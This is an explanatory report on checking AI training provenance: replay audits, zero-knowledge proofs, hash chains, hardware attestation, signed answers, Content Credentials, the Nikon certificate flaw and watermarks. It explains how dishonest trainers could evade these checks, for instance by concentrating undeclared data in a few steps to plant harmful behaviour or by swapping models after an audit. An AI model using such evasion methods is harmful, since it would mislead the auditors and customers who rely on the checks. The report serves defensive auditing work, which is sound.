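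The open-weight setting looks most promising for companies, since the training data can stay private. But most of the best-known chatbots are in the last row, so their customers can't tell whether a record describes the model they are using.

### Cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is much lower than Open-1B's. However, they measured it on two GPUs over 100 million tokens, one four-thousandth of Open-1B's training run. Nobody yet knows what the overhead would be on the thousands of GPUs that train a leading model. Verifying the finished record takes a single processor core and little memory.

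The system detected inserted, removed and substituted training text about as often as the 1% calculation predicts. It nearly always detected changes as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. These experiments spread the changes evenly through training, which makes detection easier because it creates many false steps. A developer who put the same amount of undeclared text into a handful of steps would usually escape detection.

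Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the worst case it covers, someone has altered only the weights without changing the sketch, and a check can find the change only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change touched 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, a check would find it about once in two million attempts. This worst case may be very hard to achieve in practice. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing the sketch, the sketch still detected the changes. But this was only one set of attempts, and others may find better methods.

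### What the record takes on trust

Liu and Sharma's paper is subtitled "trusting the training without trusting the trainer", but in the working version, the program that makes and signs the record runs on the trainer's own machine. They assume that a dishonest developer controls the training code, memory and storage. They also assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the program, whose workings they have scrambled. They call this an engineering assumption and describe some of the surrounding protections as "best-effort".

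The scrambled program is the weakest part of the design. A graduate student exaggerating a result probably won't reverse-engineer it, but a company facing a billion-dollar copyright claim could hire people who would. Liu and Sharma say that a cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program but would be slower. Another possibility is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded.

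They make several other assumptions:

- **One attempt per run.** The scrambled program generates a fresh random number for each run. The verifier allows one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. If a developer could restart without penalty, it could try again until no check hit a false step.
- **An honest starting point.** The verifier sees the starting weights and assumes that nobody has hidden undeclared information in them. This is easy to accept for random weights. If the developer fine-tunes an existing model, the record covers only the fine-tuning.
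- **Small training code.** A developer could in principle hide data inside the program that performs the updates, so the software measures the program's size.
- **Sound cryptography.** Nobody can produce two files with the same hash or forge a signature.

Of these, the starting point matters most for copyright. If somebody fine-tunes a model trained on pirated books, the record can accurately list a few thousand licensed documents and omit the books.

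### Checking a hired trainer

Replay is easier to arrange when the auditor already has the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) considers a client who sends its own data to an outside provider for fine-tuning and wants to know whether the provider did the work as agreed. A dishonest provider could skip updates, change the settings or invent the training logs.

The provider commits to a record of every training step and saves regular checkpoints. The auditor picks random steps to replay only after the provider has sealed the whole record. The auditor needs the same type of hardware and software as the provider so that it can require the replayed results to match exactly.

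The auditor uses the provider's own logs to choose which steps to replay. It ranks steps by how abruptly the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then takes most of its sample from the most unusual 15%. Because the provider might have faked the logs, the auditor draws the rest from all the remaining steps and relies on replay to decide whether anything is wrong.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false loss, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The audit drew ten steps at random. It passed the first seven and rejected the eighth, because replaying that step showed that the weights had moved when the provider had reported no movement. The audit stopped there, and separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

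Xia and colleagues measured the time saved by using the logs on a smaller model. When the planted fault was a wrong learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), using the logs reduced audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another, compared with choosing steps at random. When the fault was skipped updates, using the logs led the auditor to check the wrong steps, and the audit took 38% longer. They had also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

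Small samples are a problem here too. An auditor who checks ten random steps out of 200 has a 23% chance of hitting at least one of five faulty steps. That might deter a provider who would lose a valuable contract, but it doesn't much help a client who needs to know that this particular model is sound. A provider who trains faithfully on the client's dataset will also pass the audit, even if that dataset contains something harmful.

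### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it ran every training step correctly on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. The verifier wouldn't need to trust a scrambled program or rerun any of the training.

The proof is difficult to make because it takes so much computation and memory. The prover has to translate the calculation into equations and account for every intermediate value. In their review of the field, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and that the prover can do this on one GPU only by handling the layers one at a time.

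Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves complete training steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains, so the verifier needs only the last. For a 10.1-million-parameter version of the network, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, it would take about six months to prove as many steps as there were in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, even though the network is less than a tenth of GPT-2's size.

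Some systems are much faster. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with about 10 million parameters. For large language models, the best results are for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would need between one and three days of proving, which a bank or a hospital might accept. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps and changes all of its weights, so this approach is still impractical for it.

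*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but the proof covers the finished model's scores on selected texts, not its training steps. This avoids the computation needed to prove those steps. The developer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Since the auditor picks the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to do well on them.

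The three kinds of proof compare as follows:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

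The zkLLMPoT times cover only the main operations in the model. Liang and colleagues timed these separately on made-up numbers and added the times together, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

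A proof like this would help a customer check whether a model is as good as advertised. It doesn't show what data the model was trained on, because two developers with completely different datasets could prove the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

zkLLMPoT could still help an author who has planted a marker text and needs probabilities that a commercial service doesn't reveal. The developer could prove what those probabilities are without releasing its model's weights. But it would have to agree to the test, and a developer that had trained on the author's work would have little reason to.

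### If the proof were perfect

Even if these problems were solved and a developer could cheaply prove that it trained a model on exactly the files it declared, the author of one of those files might still have a good claim against the developer, because a pirated novel and a purchased one can contain the same words. If Anthropic had both a pirated copy of a novel and a scan of a printed copy it had bought, a search for passages from the novel would find a match whichever copy it trained on. To tell them apart, an auditor would need receipts or small differences between the files, such as scanning errors.

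*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof that also covers licences. The developer commits to a list of each item's source and licence, then proves that every batch came from the list and stayed within quotas, such as a maximum share from one supplier. This would stop a developer from exceeding a limit in its contract without being detected. But someone still has to enter the licences, and Longpre and colleagues found that such labels are often wrong.

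Proving which data a model was trained on wouldn't make that data accurate. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that when a program fetches a weather report, cryptography can show which website the report came from but not that it's raining in New York. Donaghy and colleagues accept a similar limit for Open-1B. Their audit doesn't remove any bias in the training data, although anyone can read the data to look for it.

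The declared files may also be synthetic data, in which case the proof would not cover the data used to train the model that generated them. To meet Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data, that model's developer would need a separate proof, made during training, and most models now in use have no such proof.

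## Signed records that link dataset, model and answer

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs test a single training run, but a certificate usually has to cover which version of the dataset went into the run, which weights came out, and which weights are being used to answer customers a year later. Different teams, and often different companies, handle these stages. To follow a model through all of them, an auditor needs records that identify every file by its hash and are signed by whoever handled it.

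### The record and the gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper from March 2026, proposes one signed record for a model's training and another for its release. The training record covers the data, the code, the surrounding software, the settings and the run itself. Signing it and tying it to the model takes four steps:

1. The developer hashes the finished weights file.
2. It writes its claims in in-toto, an open format for statements about how someone built a piece of software, and puts the hash of the weights in each statement.
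3. It signs the statements through Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to an online identity and lists them in a public log.
4. Anyone who downloads the model hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the statements, and checks the signatures.

Nobody can then attach a clean model's record to a different model, or replace the weights under an old file name without detection. But the developer still writes the claims, so a signed record that left out scraped songs would pass every check.

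The release record lists a model's file format, any embedded code, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs, because some model files can run programs on the computer that loads them.

A "promotion gate" checks both records before a company moves a model into training, fine-tuning or deployment. It verifies any signatures, refuses unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the decision. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The file is unsigned and its format lets code run when it is loaded, so the gate quarantines it and lists what the publisher would have to supply. Quarantine is a sensible compromise because so few models come with a signed history that blocking the rest would leave companies few models to use.

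The paper describes a planned evaluation but has no results yet. The evaluation would test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with hidden backdoors, and would measure delays and false alarms. It would report coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. That measure could overstate how well the gate works, since a rule that quarantines every unsigned model would fire on most attacks but also on most harmless models. None of the planned tests involves a developer who signs a false account of its training data.

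*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of audit logs, provenance records and similar mechanisms, and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

### A chain of three entries

Developers can protect a log against later editing with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a short one, with invented four-character hashes:

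| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Loaded dataset A | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | Trained for 10,000 steps | 4c1e | 9b07 |
| 3 | Saved the final weights | 9b07 | e2d5 |

If the developer later changes "dataset A" to "dataset B" in the first entry, the hash of that entry becomes, say, 71aa. The second entry still contains 4c1e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice. The developer could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so it has to give the last hash, e2d5, to an auditor or a public log before it has any reason to cheat.

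If the developer also trained on a folder of pirated novels and never logged it, the chain would still have the same three entries, and every hash would match. An auditor wouldn't find a missing entry, because nobody removed one. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, build a chained training ledger of this kind and claim only "record integrity" for it, not that the training was computed correctly. Training Witnesses closes this gap by fingerprinting the weights in every entry.

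### Billions of items

A dataset entry in the log must identify every item in a corpus that may hold billions. Xu and colleagues use a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This hash, the root, changes if any document changes, and is 32 bytes long however large the corpus is.

For a billion documents, the bottom row of hashes takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. To prove that one document is in the tree, the developer supplies about 30 other hashes, less than a kilobyte in all, and the auditor recomputes the path to the root. To record a new version with a million documents removed, the developer needs to store only a new root and a list of the removed hashes, about 32 megabytes.

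Keeping the documents is far more expensive and isn't always allowed. Anthropic, for example, has to destroy its pirated books. If a developer deletes the files but keeps the hashes, a novelist with an identical file can still find out whether it was in the corpus. But nobody can read a random sample of the documents, as China's standard requires, so the hashes are a poor substitute for anyone who doesn't know what to look for.

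### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also requires logs, but of a system's use rather than its training. The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the text as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

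Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a detailed minimum list of what must be logged. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the list covers only inputs that produced a match, an investigator may have nothing to examine when the system fails to recognise someone.

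Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Someone who sues over a job rejection a year later might find that the log no longer exists. Neither article, as adopted, requires hashes or signatures, so a provider can comply with files that its own staff can edit.

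Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which blames late technical standards among other things, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

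### When the chip signs

With hardware attestation, a processor signs the record instead of the developer. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner and operating system can't read or alter. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, were the first to use this for a broad set of claims about AI models. Their system works on training as follows:

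1. The processor starts the sealed area and hashes the program inside it.
2. The program hashes the dataset and the training settings as it loads them.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash and a hash of the results.

A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, then looks up the program's hash on a list of approved programs. If the approved program starts from random weights and reads only files that it hashes, the statement supports the claim that nothing outside the hashed dataset went into the model. The verifier can establish this without seeing the data, but learning what the dataset contains requires seeing it or relying on somebody who has. Duddu and colleagues leave facts such as the data's origin to certificates from outside bodies, since no program can compute whether a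 songwriter gave permission.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time for a training job, and 0.01% or less for all but the smallest dataset. However, the largest model had under 15 million parameters, and everything ran on an ordinary processor. One model with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, so the eighth of a second for hashing and signing was a negligible share of the total.

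Two years later, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large language models. It combined Intel processors that can seal off a whole virtual computer with Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for large models. The signed evidence includes a report the GPU generates about its own configuration.

A corpus the size of The Pile won't fit in protected memory, so the training program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk that a dishonest developer could tamper with at any time. The system therefore hashes each record as the program uses it. It combines the hashes with a method that, like addition, gives the same result in any order, so the final value identifies the dataset however the records are shuffled.

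Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. They aimed to keep overhead low relative to the same work in a sealed environment, so the sealing itself adds further overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found sealed operation feasible on a single H100 but warned operators against assuming the same overhead for every model.

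All of this evidence depends on trusting that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described and that the signing keys stay secret. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware, including ways to extract signing keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but a company under audit that owns the data centre has physical access to the machines. The evidence is stronger if an independent cloud company houses them.

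### Tracing an answer back

Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that even a perfect training record doesn't rule out a swap of models after the audit. Their prototype, AICert, used a security chip found in most servers to link fine-tuning data to the resulting weights. To rule out a swap, a customer would also need a record made when the model answers.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) specifies such a record for a funding body that uses a language model to score applications. The signed bundle contains:

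- the hash of the original application, and of the standardised version that the model received
- the hash of the model's full input, including the hidden instructions and scoring rubric
- the evaluation itself and its hash
- a measurement of the sealed environment, with the hardware's attestation report
- a timestamp from an outside authority

A rejected applicant can hash her own file and confirm that it was the one the model scored. She can't recompute the hash of the full input because she doesn't have the rubric, but an auditor who has it could check that every applicant was scored against the same rubric.

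The record also needs a hash of the weights to identify the model. *KNOX* (2026) signs this hash together with the input and output of every call. The auditor's certificate must contain the same hash. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the auditor tests a company's secret weights in a sealed environment and issues a certificate that links the weights' hash to the test scores, for instance on resistance to malicious instructions. The company later serves the model with open-source software. The hardware signs the software's hash, and the software hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the result to the signed evidence. A customer who has read the code and finds the same weights hash in the certificate and the signed evidence knows that the company is serving the audited model, without seeing its weights.

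An honest provider could still fail this comparison, because companies often compress a model before serving it by storing each weight less precisely, which changes the file's hash. PAL\*M can attest to the conversion, which would link the two hashes, but the auditor's scores would still apply only to the uncompressed model. The same weights can also produce different answers under different system prompts, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the hidden system prompt in each signed record.

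Signing an answer adds proportionally more time than signing a training run, because producing an answer is much quicker. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, a fresh hardware signature added between 39% and 3,955% to the time for one answer. They suggest having the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, then signing each answer with that key. Their table lists the overhead of this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table work out at 17% to 117%, so they seem to have printed fractions as percentages. For all but the smallest models, most of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the weights again for every answer. *Trusted Model Environment* avoids this by hashing them once, at startup.

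Storage is manageable as well. A service that answers a billion questions a day and keeps a 32-byte hash of each input and each output would accumulate about 12 terabytes in six months, not counting signatures and timestamps. Customers would have to save the text themselves to use those records later.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found no vendor that offers a certificate for each output. The closest products were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' intermediate reasoning, but these don't cover the whole path from question to answer.

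### Checking the computation instead

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing: sending some questions to a smaller model, compressing the weights, skipping layers, shortening the context, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Song argues that a receipt signed by the provider is no defence because it is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Song also rejects hardware attestation, because it moves the trust to the chip maker, and favours checking the calculation itself.

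*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a customer who rents a server to run a known model to check whether an answer came from that model. As the server answers, it commits to the intermediate numbers from each layer of the model. The customer then picks some layers to check, and the server has to supply proofs that fit both the commitment and the model. For LLaMA2, an open-weight model from Meta, the method added 0.97% to the server's time. The customer's check took 0.12% of the time needed to produce the answer and didn't require a GPU.

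Those overheads are very low, but the customer needs the model itself, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The customer also depends on a trusted party to run a one-time setup and keep part of it secret, and a spot check may miss a change in an unchecked layer. Baser and colleagues add that their checks, like zkLLMPoT's proofs, don't establish provenance.

Song's system is for models whose weights stay secret. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and settings, then answers questions as usual. A separate program later proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU, and a CPU can check a proof of that size in about a hundredth of a second. Song has not yet proved that this fast version keeps everything hidden.

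By default, a provider could replace just under half the words in every answer and always pass. Song defends this by arguing that realistic cheating is cruder. If the provider sends a question to a cheaper model, every piece of the calculation is wrong, and the samples will almost certainly expose it. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and someone could still add the word "not" to a medical answer without exceeding the limit.

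| Evidence for one answer | Whom the customer has to trust | Does the customer need the weights? | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's signed receipt | The provider | No | Very small |
| Hardware-signed record (PAL\*M) | Intel and Nvidia | No | Under 11% for common operations, plus the cost of sealing |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever ran the setup | Yes | 0.97% for the server, 0.12% for the customer |
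| FlashProve-Next | No particular party, if the cryptography holds | No | 450 seconds per proof for a very small model |

The hardware-signed record is currently the best choice for a company that wants to prove its model's identity. It works at the scale of commercial models, and even a customer who doubts Intel and Nvidia is better off with it than with only the provider's receipt.

### Records that other people hold

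An unchanged record can still be false or incomplete, and each of these faults needs a different test. Hashes and signatures expose changes. To find a false entry, an auditor has to compare it with the thing it describes, for instance by reading the contract behind the word "licensed" or replaying a logged training step. To find a missing entry, the auditor needs records that the developer didn't write:

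| Outside record | Omission it could expose | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data suppliers' invoices and delivery logs | A purchased dataset absent from the developer's list | Anything the developer took for free |
| Websites' server logs | Crawling of sites that the developer didn't declare | Pages copied from a public archive |
| Bills for rented computing | An entire training run absent from the log | Undeclared files within a logged run |
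| Answers saved by customers | Answers absent from the provider's log | Answers that nobody saved |
| A public log of dated hashes | Entries deleted after their hashes became public | Events that the developer never logged |

Suppose a cloud company's bills show a million GPU-hours and the developer's log accounts for 970,000. The auditor would know to ask whether the other 30,000 went to crashed jobs or a secret fine-tuning run. But if the developer replaced some of its licensed songs with the same amount of scraped music, the run would take just as long, so the bill would be the same.

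Suppliers and cloud companies have little reason to show their records to a voluntary certifier, but regulators can demand more from the developer itself. The European Union's 2026 amendments let the AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises directly, order them to retain documents, and appoint outside auditors to help. An inspector with those powers could compare the signed log with the disks, invoices and staff messages.

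## Content Credentials and the Nikon certificates

Hardly any company signs its chatbot's answers, but several camera makers and AI companies already sign pictures. Most of them use Content Credentials, a format for signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, developed the format. Over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals take part, according to C2PA (2025). A Content Credentials record is evidence that an image came from a particular camera or model.

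### How a file gets its credentials

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes what happens when a camera or an image generator signs a picture:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One must list actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another must contain a hash of the image.
2. It gathers these statements into a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key.
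4. It embeds the whole record in the image file, together with a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches for the holder of the key.

A viewer's software then recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers do much the same before showing a padlock next to a website's address. To get a certificate from one of these authorities, a manufacturer must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which evaluates its security.

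The hash has to leave out the record, because the record sits inside the file. Since May 2025, the specification has also let signers leave out ordinary metadata, such as the caption and date that photo software displays. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specification, calls this "weak file integrity". If a signer uses that option, someone could change a photograph's caption from one city to another and the check would still succeed.

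### Checking two pictures

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) uses an AI-generated image that Microsoft Designer signed on 17 February 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, someone who opens a file like this in Verify, C2PA's public checking tool, sees who owns the certificate and when they signed. The tool also shows the file's recorded history, including that an AI tool made the image. Verify can show this only if the generator recorded its own role, because it doesn't check the picture itself for signs of AI.

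The record for a photograph describes the camera. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item* lists the camera, the date and time, and the photographer among the details that its cameras can record. Sony opened its service, Camera Verify, to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, for $24.99 a year. Stout writes in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that a report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture and when, names who issued the report, and summarizes the edits.

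Sony's cameras also record depth, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional. This helps detect photographs of AI images displayed on a screen, although the result is sometimes inconclusive. It doesn't help detect staged scenes, which are also three-dimensional.

The result of a check depends on what has happened to the file:

| What happened | What the check reports |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has changed the file since signing | The signer, the time and the recorded history |
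| Someone altered the image without updating the record | The image and record don't match |
| Someone signed the file with a home-made certificate | The signer isn't on the trust list |
| Someone removed the record | No Content Credentials |
| A trusted camera signed a picture it hadn't taken | The signer, the time and the recorded history |

A viewer can't tell the first case from the last, and in September 2025 a photographer showed that the last could happen.

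### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographers could apply for a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) said this would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

About a week later, Adam Horshack, who owned two Z6 IIIs, got the one with a certificate to sign a picture taken mostly with the other. The camera's function for combining several exposures into one picture accepted an image from outside the camera, and the camera signed the result as if it had captured the whole picture. Nikon described the signing feature as a beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

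Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* reported. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon then told registered users by email that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

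Revocation was harsh on honest users, who lost the proof for genuine photographs, but Nikon had little choice. Nothing in the signatures distinguished the pug picture from a real photograph, so a firmware fix would stop the camera from signing new false pictures but leave the existing ones looking genuine, as Horshack had pointed out in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

The pug picture had a valid signature, but the signed claim that the camera had captured the picture was false. Horshack bypassed the cryptography without cracking it, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

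C2PA's public *FAQs* say that faking Content Credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards". The Nikon case disproves this. C2PA's engineers already knew the claim was wrong, since C2PA's list of threats includes someone feeding false data into a camera so that it signs a fake. C2PA's September 2025 explanation is more careful and says that the credentials don't verify whether the recorded information is true.

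The flaw probably did little practical harm. heise online's *Photo news* called it serious for the system but expected few fake photographs to result, because few people were using Content Credentials yet.

The service had not returned by 2 December 2026, according to Stout. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) had also found it disabled in August. Nikon released new firmware for the Z6 III in October, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists no fix for Content Credentials among the changes.

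### Why the false pictures still passed

When an authority revokes a certificate it issued, the files already signed with it don't change, so checking software has to look up the certificate's status. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that C2PA's software could do this, but that the available tools didn't do it by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, his pictures correctly failed the check. They passed with the default settings, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to change those defaults.

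C2PA's security document defines a valid file as one whose signature has not been revoked. A tool that doesn't check for revocation can therefore report a file as valid when it doesn't meet that definition.

Checking a certificate's status online every time someone views a picture takes time, needs a connection, and can reveal to somebody else what the viewer is looking at. C2PA therefore lets the signer record the certificate's status when signing and add a timestamp from a trusted outside service. Anyone can then confirm that the certificate was in good standing when the picture was signed, even if it has since expired. If a photographer's camera is later stolen, the pictures signed before the theft remain trustworthy.

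Recording the certificates' status at signing would not have helped with the Nikon flaw. The certificates were in good standing when the camera signed the false pictures, so only a later lookup could reveal the problem.

The suspension stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until it next connected to Nikon's service. Someone who wanted to sign more false pictures could keep the camera offline.

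### Pictures without credentials

A picture with no Content Credentials may be genuine or synthetic. Most existing photographs have none, and many cameras still can't add them. Stout notes that Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have yet to release a product that uses it. Anyone who runs an open image model on their own computer can also leave the credentials out.

The best-known AI services now usually include Content Credentials in their output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a test of how platforms label AI content, found C2PA records in image files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI, Runway and CapCut. But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip these records out, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. Social media platforms routinely resize and compress pictures, which breaks the match with the original hash unless the platform writes a new record.

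A platform that receives the record may not show it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* followed the Microsoft Designer image across four platforms, and LinkedIn displayed a Content Credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the AI label appeared after the person posting the image had opted into it, which someone who wants to deceive people will not do.

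In an October 2025 audit, the publication Indicator put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a tester made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms.

The table gives the March results. The last column is a calculation for an imaginary feed in which 20% of posts are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine post by mistake:

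| Platform | AI posts labelled | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | 8% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About a third | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 18% |

A missing label on Instagram lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only from 20% to 18%, so the viewer learns almost nothing from it. On LinkedIn, a missing label is modest evidence that the post is genuine.

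The results also depend on which company's model made the image. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything the tester had made with OpenAI's models. This suggests those platforms can reliably read and display the signals when a file has the right ones.

These audits counted the labels that users see. They did not measure how many records survive, because a platform can read a file's record, add a label and then discard the record, leaving a newspaper that downloads the picture with no record to check.

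### Watermarks

A watermark can survive some of the changes that remove Content Credentials. It is a faint pattern in the pixels, or in a recording's sound, that people don't notice but software can detect. It carries far less information than a signed record, perhaps only an identification number. C2PA lets software use that number to look up a stored copy of the lost record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using watermarks and signed records together, and points out that a conflict between the two gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate.

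Unlike a signature check, watermark detection depends on a statistical threshold. Suppose a generator hides a 48-bit number in each image. In an unmarked image, each bit that the detector reads has about an even chance of matching the expected one, so about 24 will match. The detector therefore needs a threshold well above 24, which leaves some room for damage to the mark:

| Matches required | Chance of flagging an unmarked image | False alarms in a billion unmarked images |
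| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 of 48 | 1 in 3.2 million | About 310 |
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 | About 360,000 |

Lowering the threshold catches more damaged watermarks but leads to many more false accusations against photographers. These figures depend on the bits from unmarked images behaving like independent coin tosses, which a developer would need to confirm on real photographs.

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) reports a test of a watermark of this kind on generated images cropped to a tenth of their original content. The detector still identified the source more than 90% of the time, with a false-positive rate below one in a million. That is impressive for such a severe crop, but the detector missed up to one in ten marked images. These error rates are also weak evidence about other watermarks or other kinds of damage.

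Viewers also need access to the right detector. In tests for *Drowning in AI Slop*, Google's Gemini detected the company's SynthID watermark in images from Google, OpenAI and Runway, but not in those from Grok, Adobe or CapCut. OpenAI's checker detected OpenAI's image but not Google's. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

A positive result can also mislead people. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a picture of a real street, the tool may watermark the entire picture. The watermark correctly shows that the tool processed the file, but viewers may wrongly conclude that AI generated the whole scene.

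### What the law requires

China, the European Union and California now require at least some companies to mark AI-made media. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the Chinese and European rules in its survey of regulation. California's law is SB 942. A later law, AB 853, amended it and postponed its start from January to August 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
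| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden labels in the file's metadata |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI output, and disclosure of deepfakes |
| California's SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detector |
| California's AB 853, for large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Show users the available provenance data and don't knowingly strip it |
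| California's AB 853, for camera makers | 1 January 2028 | Offer users the option of recording provenance data |

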